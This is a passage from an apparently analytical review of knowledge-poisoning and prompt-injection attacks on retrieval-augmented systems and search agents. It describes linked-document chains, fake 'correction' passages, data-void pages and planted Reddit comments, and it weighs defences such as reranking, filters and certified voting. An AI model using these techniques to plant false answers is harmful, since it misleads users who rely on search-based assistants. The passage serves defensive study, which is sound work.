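Allowing a model more searches does little to counter the attack if the model doesn't use them. Dong and colleagues limited GPT-4.1-mini to three, six or nine searches. When the model could choose when to stop, the attack's success rate stayed at about 74% under all three limits because the model often stopped early. When the software made it use every search, the rate was 49.9% with three searches, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. In separate single-search tests on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking for more reasoning gave no clear improvement. New evidence may therefore help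 more than further reasoning about the same evidence, although nobody has tested both on the same model.

In runs with exactly three searches, the poisoned page did more harm when it appeared in the third search than in the first. An agent that meets a false claim early can still find contradicting evidence in later searches. The page's position in the prompt could be another cause, but the success rate stayed between 90.1% and 94.6% when the page was moved within a single list of results.

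If early pages usually steered agents off course, a poisoned page should have done the most damage in the first search. But the test questions gave early pages little opportunity to steer the agent. One asks which antivirus software offers the best protection, for instance, and the agent can look up the answer without first identifying someone or something else.

The way Dong and colleagues chose their cases probably exaggerates the benefit of repeated search. They kept a case only if the unreliable page misled Qwen3-8B in a system that searched once. Cases selected this way will tend to look less dangerous in any other system. The comparison between three, six and nine forced searches is more convincing because they didn't use any of those settings to select the cases.

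### Leading the agent through several documents

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) argues that an attacker has to control a series of searches to change the outcome of multi-step reasoning, and describes an attack that does this with linked documents. The first document matches a query the agent is likely to write and directs the agent to search for an obscure term. Only the attacker's documents match that term, so the next search returns another of them. Each document leads to the next, and the last one supplies the target answer.

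The researchers tested two agent systems, ReAct and WebThinker, with two models each. WebThinker is designed for models trained to reason. The questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, which are all collections of multi-step questions. Each cell gives PoisonedRAG's success rate, then KidnapRAG's.

| System and model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8% → 39% | 10% → 66% | 2% → 54% |
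| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 8% → 64% | 4% → 78% | 0% → 62% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 4% → 51% | 5% → 57% | 2% → 46% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9% → 23% | 7% → 53% | 2% → 39% |

Most of the other earlier attacks also rarely produced the target answer. One that combined several kinds of planted instruction produced it 30% to 46% of the time against ReAct with the Qwen model, but almost never worked on the other three models.

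PoisonedRAG's rates of 0% to 10% are far below the 44% that Korn measured for a single CorruptRAG passage in repeated search. The difference in target answers probably explains much of the gap. In the experiment shown here, Choi and colleagues tried to make the agent give the same harmful response to every question. An agent asked about two kinds of orchid has good reason to reject that response, whereas Korn's false answers were plausible replies to the question. Choi and colleagues also did not test CorruptRAG or AuthChain, which are more persuasive than PoisonedRAG in one-step systems.

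An attack can also lower accuracy without producing the target answer, and a test that counts only target answers would miss this. PoisonedRAG reduced the share of correct HotpotQA answers from 68% to 44% for ReAct with Qwen2.5, and from 71% to 64% for WebThinker with QwQ.

To test whether the linking mattered, the researchers merged the documents into one while keeping their content. Success on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% with Qwen2.5 and from 51% to 6% with QwQ. Spreading the content over several searches therefore made the attack stronger, but the merged version still succeeded 41% and 25% of the time on MuSiQue.

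Longer chains helped up to a point. On HotpotQA with QwQ, the success rate was 19% with no linking documents between the first and the last, 51% with three, and 31% with four.

KidnapRAG differs greatly from single-document poisoning. The researchers wrote five documents for every query they saw the agent make, and the linked documents give the agent instructions instead of false evidence. Like AdversarialCoT, the main version relies on a system that shows its intermediate steps. Without access to those steps, the attack still succeeded on 23% to 38% of questions with WebThinker's two models.

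These results suggest that one passage can give a false answer or send the agent in a new direction, but can't also fill the next search's results with supporting text. An attacker with one passage needs the agent to stop early, retrieve the same passage again, or find unpoisoned pages that happen to fit the false reasoning, as the pages about Ed O'Brien did.

### Writing for the agent's queries

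An attack may lose little effectiveness when an agent writes its own queries, if the attacker can guess how the agent will search. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *ADMIT*, an attack on systems that check whether a claim is true. Each crafted passage opens with several questions that a fact-checker might search for, so it does not depend on one wording. The attacker also collects real evidence against the false verdict and revises the passage until a stand-in model returns that verdict even when given some of the evidence.

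Wu and colleagues tested a ReAct agent running GPT-4o on 100 claims from each of four datasets, with five crafted passages per claim. The agent's searches returned at least 98% of the crafted passages. The agent gave the false verdict for 88% to 94% of claims, compared with 78% to 95% for GPT-4o with a single search. Repeated search made the system more vulnerable on three of the four datasets.

The number of passages makes a large difference, which helps explain why this seems to contradict Korn's results. Each search returned five passages, and the attacker had enough text to fill all five whenever the agent's query came close to one the attacker expected. Searching again then brings up more of the attacker's evidence. In the single-search system, one crafted passage per claim succeeded only 23% to 44% of the time. A false verdict may also be easier to produce than a particular false answer,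 because the model has only three verdicts to choose from.

One passage can still cover several steps if the attacker knows them in advance. In a smaller test, Wu and colleagues divided 50 complex claims into 132 simpler ones, wrote false text for each, and combined the text into one passage per original claim. GPT-4o judged each original claim from five retrieved passages and gave the false verdict for 42% of them. The researchers did not test the combined passages against an agent that investigates each simpler claim separately, which could look for honest evidence on each one.

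## What reranking, filtering and voting achieve

Repeated search weakens some attacks as a side effect. Operators can also add defences at several points between the search and the answer. Most of these lower attack success in tests, but a single well-written passage still gets through often enough to matter. The most effective defences tend either to take the most computing time or to block the most correct answers.

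The broadest comparison is RAG Security Bench (RSB), a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that tests seven defences against 13 attacks. Seven of the attacks push a chosen false answer, and the other six try to make the system refuse to answer. Filters that look for crafted text made almost no difference to most attacks. Better prompts and retrieval procedures helped against forced refusals but offered little protection against false answers. Defences that combined the two approaches did best but only partly stopped the attacks.

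In the same benchmark, extra unpoisoned passages defended against some attacks better than others. On HotpotQA, they cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 81% to 20%, and that of the rewritten version of CorruptRAG from 99% to 47%.

### Hybrid search and reranking

A reranker processes the question and passage together, so it is more likely than a dense retriever to detect a passage whose first line matches the question but whose remaining text fits it poorly. Hybrid search adds BM25, so a crafted passage has to score well on word overlap as well as vector similarity.

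Qian tested both against SilentRetrieval, which optimises a copy of a top-ranked genuine passage and adds a false sentence to it. The language model received the top five passages.

| System | Crafted passage in top ten | In top five | Questions given the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever alone | 84.6% | 76.8% | 57.5% |
| With BM25 | 79.2% | 68.1% | 52.3% |
| With a small reranker | 73.2% | 62.4% | 46.8% |
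| With both | 67.3% | 54.7% | 41.5% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the adoption rate, which is 75% to 77% in every row. Reranking and hybrid search therefore reduced how often crafted passages were retrieved, but barely changed how often the model adopted them once retrieved. Lowering the adoption rate requires a different defence.

The reranker added about 120 milliseconds per question, which most products could tolerate. A reranker ten times larger lowered the top-ten rate from 73.2% to 68.4% and took 340 milliseconds.

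An attacker who knows about the reranker can include its score in the optimisation. Qian's adapted passages reached the top ten for 79.4% of questions against the reranker alone, and for 71.6% against the reranker and BM25 together. In the second case the attacker recovered only a quarter of the loss, and overall success rose from 41.5% to 44.1%. Each passage took 51 minutes to optimise instead of 15. The attacker had access to the same family of reranker as the defender, and Qian did not try the adapted attack on the larger rerankers.

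BM25 probably helps less against passages that copy the question, since these match every word of it.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, published at ICML 2026, reports a far larger benefit from reranking. Its system retrieved 100 passages, reranked them and kept five. The researchers trained the reranker on 1,000 ordinary questions from the same dataset as the test questions, without any crafted text. They also added the question to every candidate passage before reranking, so a crafted passage gained no advantage from already containing it. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with Llama3-8B and five crafted passages per question.

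| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| New attack, prose only | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| New attack, with character edits | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

CorruptRAG's fixed template almost stopped working, presumably because little in it is relevant once the copied question no longer counts. SilentRetrieval doesn't rely on a copied question, which may be why reranking hurt it much less in Qian's test.

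In the paper's own attack, a language model writes a focused, encyclopaedic paragraph supporting the false answer. That paragraph alone succeeded on 63.0% of questions despite the MiniLM reranker. An optimiser with white-box access to the reranker then changes about 1% of the characters to raise the passage's score. One edited passage per question succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions items and 31.6% of MS MARCO items, outperforming five PoisonedRAG passages on the same system.

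Edits made for one reranker don't seem to help at all against another, although the paper describes the edited passages as transferring well. On MS MARCO, passages edited for ELECTRA succeeded on 39.4% of questions when the system used MiniLM, while unedited ones succeeded on 40.6%. In the three other pairings reported for MS MARCO and HotpotQA, the difference between edited and unedited passages ranged from −2.6 to +0.2 points. An operator with a private reranker would probably avoid the effect of the edits but would still be exposed to the well-written passages.

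These success rates may be high partly because the system was weak. Without an attack, it answered only 33.4% of the Natural Questions items correctly, compared with 70% or more in several other studies. The rerankers raised that figure to 37.4% and 41.4%, so reranking is useful even without an attack.

### Why fluency filters miss ordinary prose

The oldest filter looks for text that reads badly. It computes perplexity, which for a passage of n tokens is

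PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

A perplexity of 30 means the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens at each step. Optimisers that swap tokens without regard for meaning can produce text with a perplexity in the hundreds. But a false paragraph written by a language model has low perplexity, because another language model can easily predict it.

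Qian measured how often four filters flagged three kinds of crafted passage. These included passages from an optimiser with no fluency constraint and from a version of GASLITE that keeps its text readable.

| Filter | Garbled text | Readable GASLITE | SilentRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 89.3% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| Simplified version of RAGuard | 67.8% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
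| Distance from typical vectors | 72.4% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

The perplexity filter hardly separates SilentRetrieval's passages from genuine text. Qian chose the limit of 50 because about 95% of genuine Natural Questions passages fall below it, so the filter also flags nearly 5% of those. Qian gives no false-alarm rate for the other three filters, so it is hard to tell whether catching a third of the crafted passages is useful. People did little better than GPT-4. Ten annotators flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's passages as suspicious and 7.3% of genuine ones.

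Published filters often look much stronger than this. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) traced part of that strength to how researchers build their test passages. A filter can learn to spot the question copied at the start of each PoisonedRAG passage without examining the claim that follows.

Kumar and Sahaym tested RAGuard, which compares how predictable the two halves of a passage are and how closely the passage matches the question. It missed 19.1% of PoisonedRAG's own Natural Questions passages. When they deleted only the copied question from each passage, RAGuard missed 76.3%, and 93% of the shortened passages still reached the top ten in a corpus of about 24,000. A simple perplexity filter missed every passage in both versions.

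Some filters look for groups of similar passages instead. The first stage of a defence called TrustRAG clusters the retrieved text, and it caught nearly all of PoisonedRAG's passages even without the copied question. But PoisonedRAG adds five similar passages per question. A single crafted passage has no similar ones to cluster with, so operators can learn little from results like this about a single-passage attack. Such results can also mislead because a filter can catch poisoned passages by removing everything. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five passages, the filter removed all five for 84 of 100 questions, which left the model with no evidence.

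Of the 21 published defence evaluations surveyed, at least eight used crafted text that contained the question, and five more used text identifiable by its length or repetition. Twelve gave no false-alarm rate for the filter as deployed. This matters because crafted passages are presumably rare in real use. RAGuard missed 19.1% of crafted passages and discarded 6.5% of honest ones. If one retrieved passage in 10,000 were crafted, such a filter would discard about 650 honest passages and catch an average of 0.8 crafted ones per 10,000 retrieved. With five passages per question and independent errors, 29% of ordinary questions would lose at least one honest passage.

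### Counting overlapping words

A crafted passage has to match the question and carry the answer, often in little space. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter on this. For each retrieved passage, a small language model answers the question from that passage alone. The filter, FilterRAG, then computes

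density = (occurrences in the passage of words similar to those in the question or answer) / (number of different words in the passage)

and discards passages at or above a limit. Suppose a passage has 12 such occurrences. With 40 different words its density is 0.30, and FilterRAG's default limit of 0.2 removes it. With 100 different words the density is 0.12 and the passage stays.

On MS MARCO with GPT-4, the filter lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 82.4% to 9.0%. Accuracy was 84.0%, close to the 85.1% of a system with no crafted text. The limit needs careful tuning. At 0.1, the attack succeeded only 5.0% of the time, but accuracy dropped to 62.4% because the filter also discarded legitimate passages. At 0.3, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time. A second version of the filter, which feeds several features to a trained classifier, gave slightly better accuracy in most tests.

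Legitimate text can be dense for the same reason as crafted text. A help page that repeats the airplane-mode question and answers it in one line would score high, even though it is the page the user most needs. The experiment may not measure how common this is, because Edemacu and colleagues used exactly two crafted and two clean passages per question and kept two of the four. They also tested only the PoisonedRAG attack.

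An attacker can lower the density by writing a longer passage with more varied words. This may weaken the match with the question, as in the earlier toy calculation, so the filter at least makes the attacker's two aims harder to achieve together. But SilentRetrieval and AuthChain already use longer passages than PoisonedRAG, and nobody has measured how many of these passages FilterRAG would catch.

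### One passage, one vote

Voting leaves the crafted passage in the retrieved set but limits it to one vote, however persuasive it is. The system gives the model one passage at a time, collects an answer from each and returns the most common answer. Because the model reads each passage in a separate call, a CorruptRAG passage that calls the right answer outdated can't discredit the other passages.

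With k = 5 and one crafted passage, the outcome depends on how many of the four honest passages answer the question. The table covers the case where the model abstains on the honest passages that don't answer it.

| Honest passages that give the right answer | Votes for right and false answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 1 | Right answer |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | Right answer |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | Tie |
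| 0 | 0 to 1 | Target answer |

Abstentions must not count as votes, or three passages with no information would outvote one that has the answer. The tie is common on Natural Questions, where the top five usually include only one passage that supports the right answer.

Qian's results fit this picture.

| Defence | Questions given the target answer | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
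| Voting on five passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Voting on ten passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| Hybrid search, reranker and voting on five | 25.6% | 6× |
| Hybrid search, reranker and voting on ten | 21.3% | 11× |

Voting on five passages lowered the adoption rate from about 75% to 50%, so the crafted passage still decided the answer in half of the cases where it reached the vote. Adding hybrid search and reranking also lowered the retrieval rate, and the two effects roughly multiply. Using ten passages instead of five gained another 4.3 points but took almost twice as long, so the five-passage version, at six times the baseline running time, looks like the better choice.

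Qian reports only attack success for these systems, so it is unclear whether a question that no longer gets the target answer gets the right answer, another wrong answer, or none.

### RobustRAG and its certificate

Most results in this field apply only to the attacks that researchers tried. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee that covers every possible crafted passage. Their defence, RobustRAG, is the basis for Qian's voting test.

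The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the system reads k passages and the attacker can insert up to k′ of them. Each insertion pushes out the lowest-ranked honest passage, so the top k − k′ honest passages stay. Let the leading answer among them have v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer must win if

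v₁ − v₂ > k′

The condition doesn't depend on the wording or rank of the crafted passages, and it holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. With k = 5 and k′ = 1, two honest votes for the right answer and none for any other are enough, because 2 − 0 is greater than 1, but a single honest vote is not enough.

Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from the answer to each passage and counts each keyword once per answer. It keeps keywords that appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and asks the model to answer from those keywords alone. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in two, so a single crafted passage can't add a keyword that no other answer contains. If only five do, one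 appearance is enough, and a single crafted passage can add its own keyword. A second version adds up the model's probabilities for the next word across passages, which works better for long answers.

Xiang and colleagues used ten Google Search passages per question, one of which the attacker controlled. The certificate guaranteed the right answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions. For short free-text answers, it did so for 31% to 38% of questions about recent news and 26% to 36% of Natural Questions items. The system did better than its guarantee when tested on actual PoisonedRAG passages. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, attack success fell from 37% to 12% or 7%, depending on the version of the system, and accuracy was 63% to 64%. Accuracy without an attack was nearly unchanged in most of the question-answering tests.

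The guarantee holds only if honest passages that answer the question outnumber crafted ones. With five of ten passages corrupted, the certified accuracy was zero. The researchers also considered only questions that a single passage can answer. If one passage names Radiohead's singer and another gives Thom Yorke's date of birth, a model that reads them separately can't connect the two. Researchers compute the certificate on a test set, using passages they know to be clean and the correct answers, so an operator can't use it to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

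Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Xiang and colleagues measured 1.2 to 3.7 times the normal running time, because each of the ten calls contains only one passage and is much shorter than a call with all ten. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, RobustRAG took about 7.5 times as long as the undefended system.

An attacker can counter voting by adding more passages. The same paper tested RobustRAG with five crafted passages per question in a system that read five, and the success of the edited attack fell only from 72.2% to 69.2%. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because the test falls outside its conditions, but anyone who can publish one web page can usually publish several. Other checks for agreement have the same weakness. Kumar and Sahaym tried a filter that keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other. On PoisonedRAG's five agreeing passages, it missed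 93.5% of the crafted text, removed 45.8% of the honest text, and took over seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

An attacker limited to one passage can still look for questions that no honest page answers, where that passage casts the only vote.

### Asking the model what it already knows

A model's training can supply evidence that the retrieved passages lack. AstuteRAG has the model write down relevant information from its training, compare this with the passages and reconcile the differences over several rounds. InstructRAG stays closer to the retrieved text by having the model explain how the passages support an answer and choose the best-supported answer.

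*One Shot Dominance* tested both against AuthChain, whose passages cover every part of the question and add an institution's endorsement. The table shows results averaged over six models, with one crafted passage per question.

| System | Measure | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Attack success | 87.0% | 81.5% | 77.8% |
| InstructRAG | Attack success | 46.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
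| InstructRAG | Accuracy, clean → attacked | 80.3% → 51.3% | 82.8% → 56.8% | 75.7% → 54.2% |
| AstuteRAG | Attack success | 41.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| AstuteRAG | Accuracy, clean → attacked | 77.2% → 53.0% | 88.2% → 63.0% | 80.8% → 62.8% |

Both defences cut AuthChain's success rate by roughly half or more, but a single passage still lowered AstuteRAG's accuracy by 18 to 25 points. Against the same defence, plain PoisonedRAG passages succeeded on only 8% to 16% of questions. AuthChain often overrode the model's own knowledge, even when the model explicitly consulted that knowledge.

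How well a defence works also depends on the model. Against DeepSeek-V3 defended by AstuteRAG, AuthChain succeeded on 11% of questions from MS MARCO and Natural Questions, compared with 30% and 47% respectively for GPT-3.5. A newer model might resist the attack better still, but the attacker in these tests had not revised any passages to get past AstuteRAG.

The study did not include CorruptRAG, which would probably be a harder test. AstuteRAG may not flag a passage claiming that the answer recently changed, because the model's training can't rule out a recent change.

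### Who wrote the passage

Every defence discussed so far assesses a passage by its text or by its agreement with other text, whereas provenance checks assess it by its source. *One Shot Dominance* recommends comparing new information with trusted sources before adding it to the corpus, and judging the evidence for a claim separately from the authority it invokes. This is sensible because anyone can write that an aviation federation has confirmed something, but a page on the federation's own website is some evidence that the federation said it. The paper doesn't test any of its recommendations.

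Good measurements of source trust are scarce. Kumar and Sahaym tested a version of their filter that learns which sources to trust, but the source label alone perfectly separated crafted from honest passages in their data, so they make no claim for it. Real attackers use sources that also carry honest text. The false report in the ConfusedPilot scenario came from an ordinary employee, and good and bad Wikipedia edits appear at the same web address.

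Human reviewers would have to catch the poisoned passages that source labels can't. Qian asked three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience whether passages would survive a first check of new pages. They expected 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages to survive, compared with 34% of PoisonedRAG's. The test included no genuine paragraphs for comparison, and real editors can also look at an account's history and the references it cites.

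Weighting votes by how much the system trusts each source can stop outdated pages from outvoting a correct new one. In the earlier example of a newly appointed chief executive, suppose the company's announcement competes with three older pages. A plain vote goes three to one for the wrong person. If the system gives the company's own website a weight of 4 and each older page a weight of 1, the announcement wins by four to three.

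The weight works for an attacker too. Anyone who can place a single passage on that website now has four votes, and RobustRAG's condition for one crafted passage becomes

v₁ − v₂ > w

where w is the largest weight the attacker could obtain. With w = 4, the right answer needs a lead of more than four ordinary pages, which few questions in the standard test sets could supply. Heavy weights are therefore only safe for sources that outsiders can't write to, and many true facts first appear somewhere else, such as in a local newspaper or a specialist's blog.

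A stricter rule would accept a new claim only after a second independent source has reported it. This blocks most single-passage attacks, but it also delays every true fact that only one source has reported. The delay might be reasonable for a medical question but pointless for a restaurant's opening hours. When the operator can't tell a false update from a real one, the system can give both answers with their sources and dates, much as Copilot did with the two sales reports.

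## How far benchmark results carry over to live search

Most attack and defence figures so far come from test systems that researchers built, using a corpus and scoring rule of their own. Either choice can change a success rate by tens of percentage points. Public search products also rank pages by signals that these systems lacked, and they are harder to test because a page planted on the open web can mislead real people.

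### ToxicRAG's small index

ToxicRAG, an attack that Lu and colleagues released in September 2026, shows how much attack results depend on the index. A language model writes each crafted passage as news of a correction. The passage presents the right answer as an outdated belief, invents events that overturned it, and lists institutions said to accept the target answer now. In one example, newly found studio contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*.

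A stand-in model then answers the question using only the passage. If the answer lacks the target words, the attacker's model revises the passage. Neither allowing more revisions nor naming 25 institutions instead of five changed much.

Lu and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions per dataset and added one passage for each. The attack succeeded less often as the index grew.

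| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean passages in the index | 115–127 | 200 | 9,139 |
| Crafted share of the index | 44–47% | 33% | 1% |
| Crafted share of the top five | 47% | 42% | 14% |
| Questions with any crafted passage in the top five | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Questions given the target answer | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

On Natural Questions, an average of 2.35 of the five retrieved passages were crafted, mostly for other questions. Picking five passages at random would have returned at least one crafted passage about 95% of the time (1 − 0.55⁵), so the 100% in the table is no evidence that these passages rank well.

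MS MARCO gives a better picture of a single-passage attack because the top five nearly always included at most one crafted passage, although the index held only about a thousandth of the full corpus. If every success needed a crafted passage in the context, the models adopted the false answer in 92% to 95% of the cases where they saw one. ToxicRAG's failures on MS MARCO therefore came mainly from the retriever missing the passage. PoisonedRAG usually failed after retrieval. At least one of its plainer passages reached the top five for 88% of questions, but the attack succeeded on only 34% to 43%.

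It is less clear how much the small index raised success on Natural Questions. Crafted passages for other questions took places that would have gone to closer matches in the full corpus, some of which might have supported the right answer. But the index did contain genuine evidence, since its clean passages were the ones annotators had marked as relevant. PoisonedRAG also gained no obvious advantage from the small index. One passage per question succeeded on 30% to 46% of the items there, while Zou and colleagues measured 48% with one crafted passage among five from the full corpus.

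Lu and colleagues also varied the size of a HotpotQA index from 1,000 to 100,000 clean passages, and ToxicRAG's success rate changed less than that of CorruptRAG's fixed template. But they filled these indexes with random passages, which rarely compete to be retrieved for a specific question. This probably also explains SilentRetrieval's slow decline in larger corpora.

The researchers warn against treating any of these results as measurements on the full corpora, and they do not claim that ToxicRAG's lead over the other attacks is statistically significant. Differences between their own experiments support this caution. With Llama-3-8B, ToxicRAG succeeded on 88% of Natural Questions items in the main comparison but on 71% in a later comparison of retrievers, even with the same retriever and number of questions. The rate also fell from 80% to 70% on HotpotQA and from 62% to 56% on MS MARCO.

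If the two Natural Questions runs used independent samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points. The 17-point gap is three times that, so something besides the choice of questions probably changed. The hosted models may have changed, because the researchers did not fix their versions. ToxicRAG's lead over the strongest rival never exceeded 11 points, so a shift of this size between runs could change which attack comes first.

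### How PoisonedRAG's 97% became 48%

Lu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response adopted the target answer. Three researchers independently labelled 300 responses, and their majority label matched the model's on 285. The older method, word matching, only checks whether the target answer appears in the response.

Qian scored several attacks both ways, with one crafted passage per Natural Questions item. Joint-GCG optimises a passage against the retriever and the language model together.

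| Attack | Target words appear | Judge finds that the response endorses them |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-GCG | 78.4% | 62.8% |
| SilentRetrieval | 68.9% | 57.5% |
| PoisonedRAG | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| GASLITE | 58.7% | 44.1% |

Word matching added 11 to 16 points. It can also change which model appears more vulnerable. SilentRetrieval worked slightly better on Qwen-7B than on GPT-3.5 when measured by word matching (61.3% against 59.4%), but the judge found more endorsements from GPT-3.5 (51.7% against 48.6%).

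Zou and colleagues originally reported a 97% success rate for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, about twice the 48.2% in Qian's test. Qian's result was 64.3% when scored by word matching, so scoring accounts for 16 points of the difference. The other 33 points come from several changes. Qian added one passage per question instead of five, but also used a different model (Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of PaLM 2), a smaller corpus, new target answers and a new implementation of the attack.

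The number of passages could explain all of those 33 points, because Zou and colleagues' success rate fell from 100% to 48% when only one of the five retrieved passages was crafted. Their 97% figure is sound for an attacker who can fill the context, but it is far too high for a single page.

### One new page on the live web

BBC reporter Thomas Germain's article about his hot dog eating is the best-known case of a single page changing AI answers. The topic was an easy target, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the trick took about 20 minutes and that public search interest in the topic was flat. This case doesn't show how often such pages succeed, because nobody knows how many similar pages have failed. Google later revised its written spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, which it calls a clarification of rules it already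 enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested live search in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, using data voids, which are topics on which almost nothing exists online. The researchers invented 56 harmless ones, such as a claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red, and put one real web page online for each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 responses.

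The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 responses. The researchers counted a page as appearing if the response cited it, used its invented details without a link, or only listed it as a source, so this figure is not an adoption rate. Some responses also warned that the claim was unconfirmed. The system passed on the invented material with no warning in 109 responses, or about 22%.

The result depended heavily on the site that hosted the page.

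| Site | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established domain, over six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New domain, page submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New domain, page not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a benchmark, the experimenter puts the crafted passage straight into the index. In live search, the first obstacle is getting the search engine to index the page, as the zeros in the last row show. Google indexed the pages in the other two rows within 48 hours.

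Site reputation seems to have mattered a lot for Gemini and hardly at all for ChatGPT. The evidence for this is weaker because each kind of site hosted different topics, and the attack worked much more easily on some topics than on others. Guerra and colleagues also point out that their reputation categories combine a site's age, its links from other sites and its indexing.

The page's wording made less difference than one would expect from the benchmarks. Most pages included features, such as statistics and inline citations, that had predicted retrieval or citation in a preliminary study, while ten pages left them out. The researchers found no effect from these features and could rule out a doubling of the odds. Sceptical questions produced more warnings but only slightly fewer appearances of the planted page.

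These results come from questions where no honest pages compete, such as the hot dog contest. One page attached its claim to a heavily covered story, the release of the Epstein files, and it appeared in one of nine responses. One topic is not enough to establish a rate for well-covered subjects, and the researchers leave that comparison to future work.

### A few words on someone else's page

An attacker can avoid having to build a site's reputation by writing on a site that already has one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) noticed that research agents often retrieve the same Reddit threads and other user-written pages for many differently worded questions on a topic. An attacker who comments on one of these pages doesn't need to guess the agent's queries.

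The researchers ran three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) on 176 questions, using live Google results. Their software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to one search result on its way to the agent, so they didn't have to post anything online. In one run, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin alongside several real ones.

| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Invented name mentioned, if retrieved | Invented name mentioned, all runs |
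|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The abstract's range of 38% to 51% matches the middle column, so it excludes runs in which the agent never retrieved the page. Adding a name to a list of recommendations is also easier than replacing the right answer to a factual question.

The 13-word result assumes that Google would show the attacker's comment in its snippet, which is about 25 words long for each search result. The software put the attacker's words directly into the snippet, but on a real thread with hundreds of comments, Google might choose other text. Zhang and colleagues also tested a harder case, placing about 130 words at the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The agents then mentioned the invented name in 18% to 31% of runs, so the attack doesn't depend entirely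 on the snippet.

Success also varied by subject. When the agents retrieved the altered page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in most STORM and Co-STORM reports, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the altered page. In a later test on 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, Co-STORM recommended a non-existent compound 10% of the time.

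For commercial agents, the researchers could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but only three of 748 in OpenAI Deep Research's. OpenAI's agent may be much less exposed to this attack, although it could be reading such pages without citing them.

Nobody has measured how long a planted comment would survive. After an early version of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit community about supplements said that people were already trying this, and they changed their rules. Reddit responded that it has long fought spam and coordinated activity and may ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove they are human, according to *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026). Such checks have little to detect in a short comment from one ordinary account.

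### Campaigns with thousands of pages

Commercial manipulation of AI answers often involves far more than one page. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 1,985 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms. They attribute 466,357 promotional articles to it, mostly for ordinary consumer products. Many of the articles are ranked lists with the paying client at the top.

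In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, for product recommendations in categories that the network targets. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Adding copies on other sites and every page that names the client raises the figure to 20%, but that includes genuine coverage. By the narrower count, Wenxin had the highest share, at 18%, and ChatGPT cited none.

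One client, a bicycle brand, had 1,185 articles from 188 accounts. Many of them described a hierarchy of bicycle makers with "one king and four queens", and Wenxin repeated it in two of three answers. More than half of the references behind those answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. This resembles the flooding attacks described earlier, where crafted text fills most of the context, so it is poor evidence of what a single article could have done.

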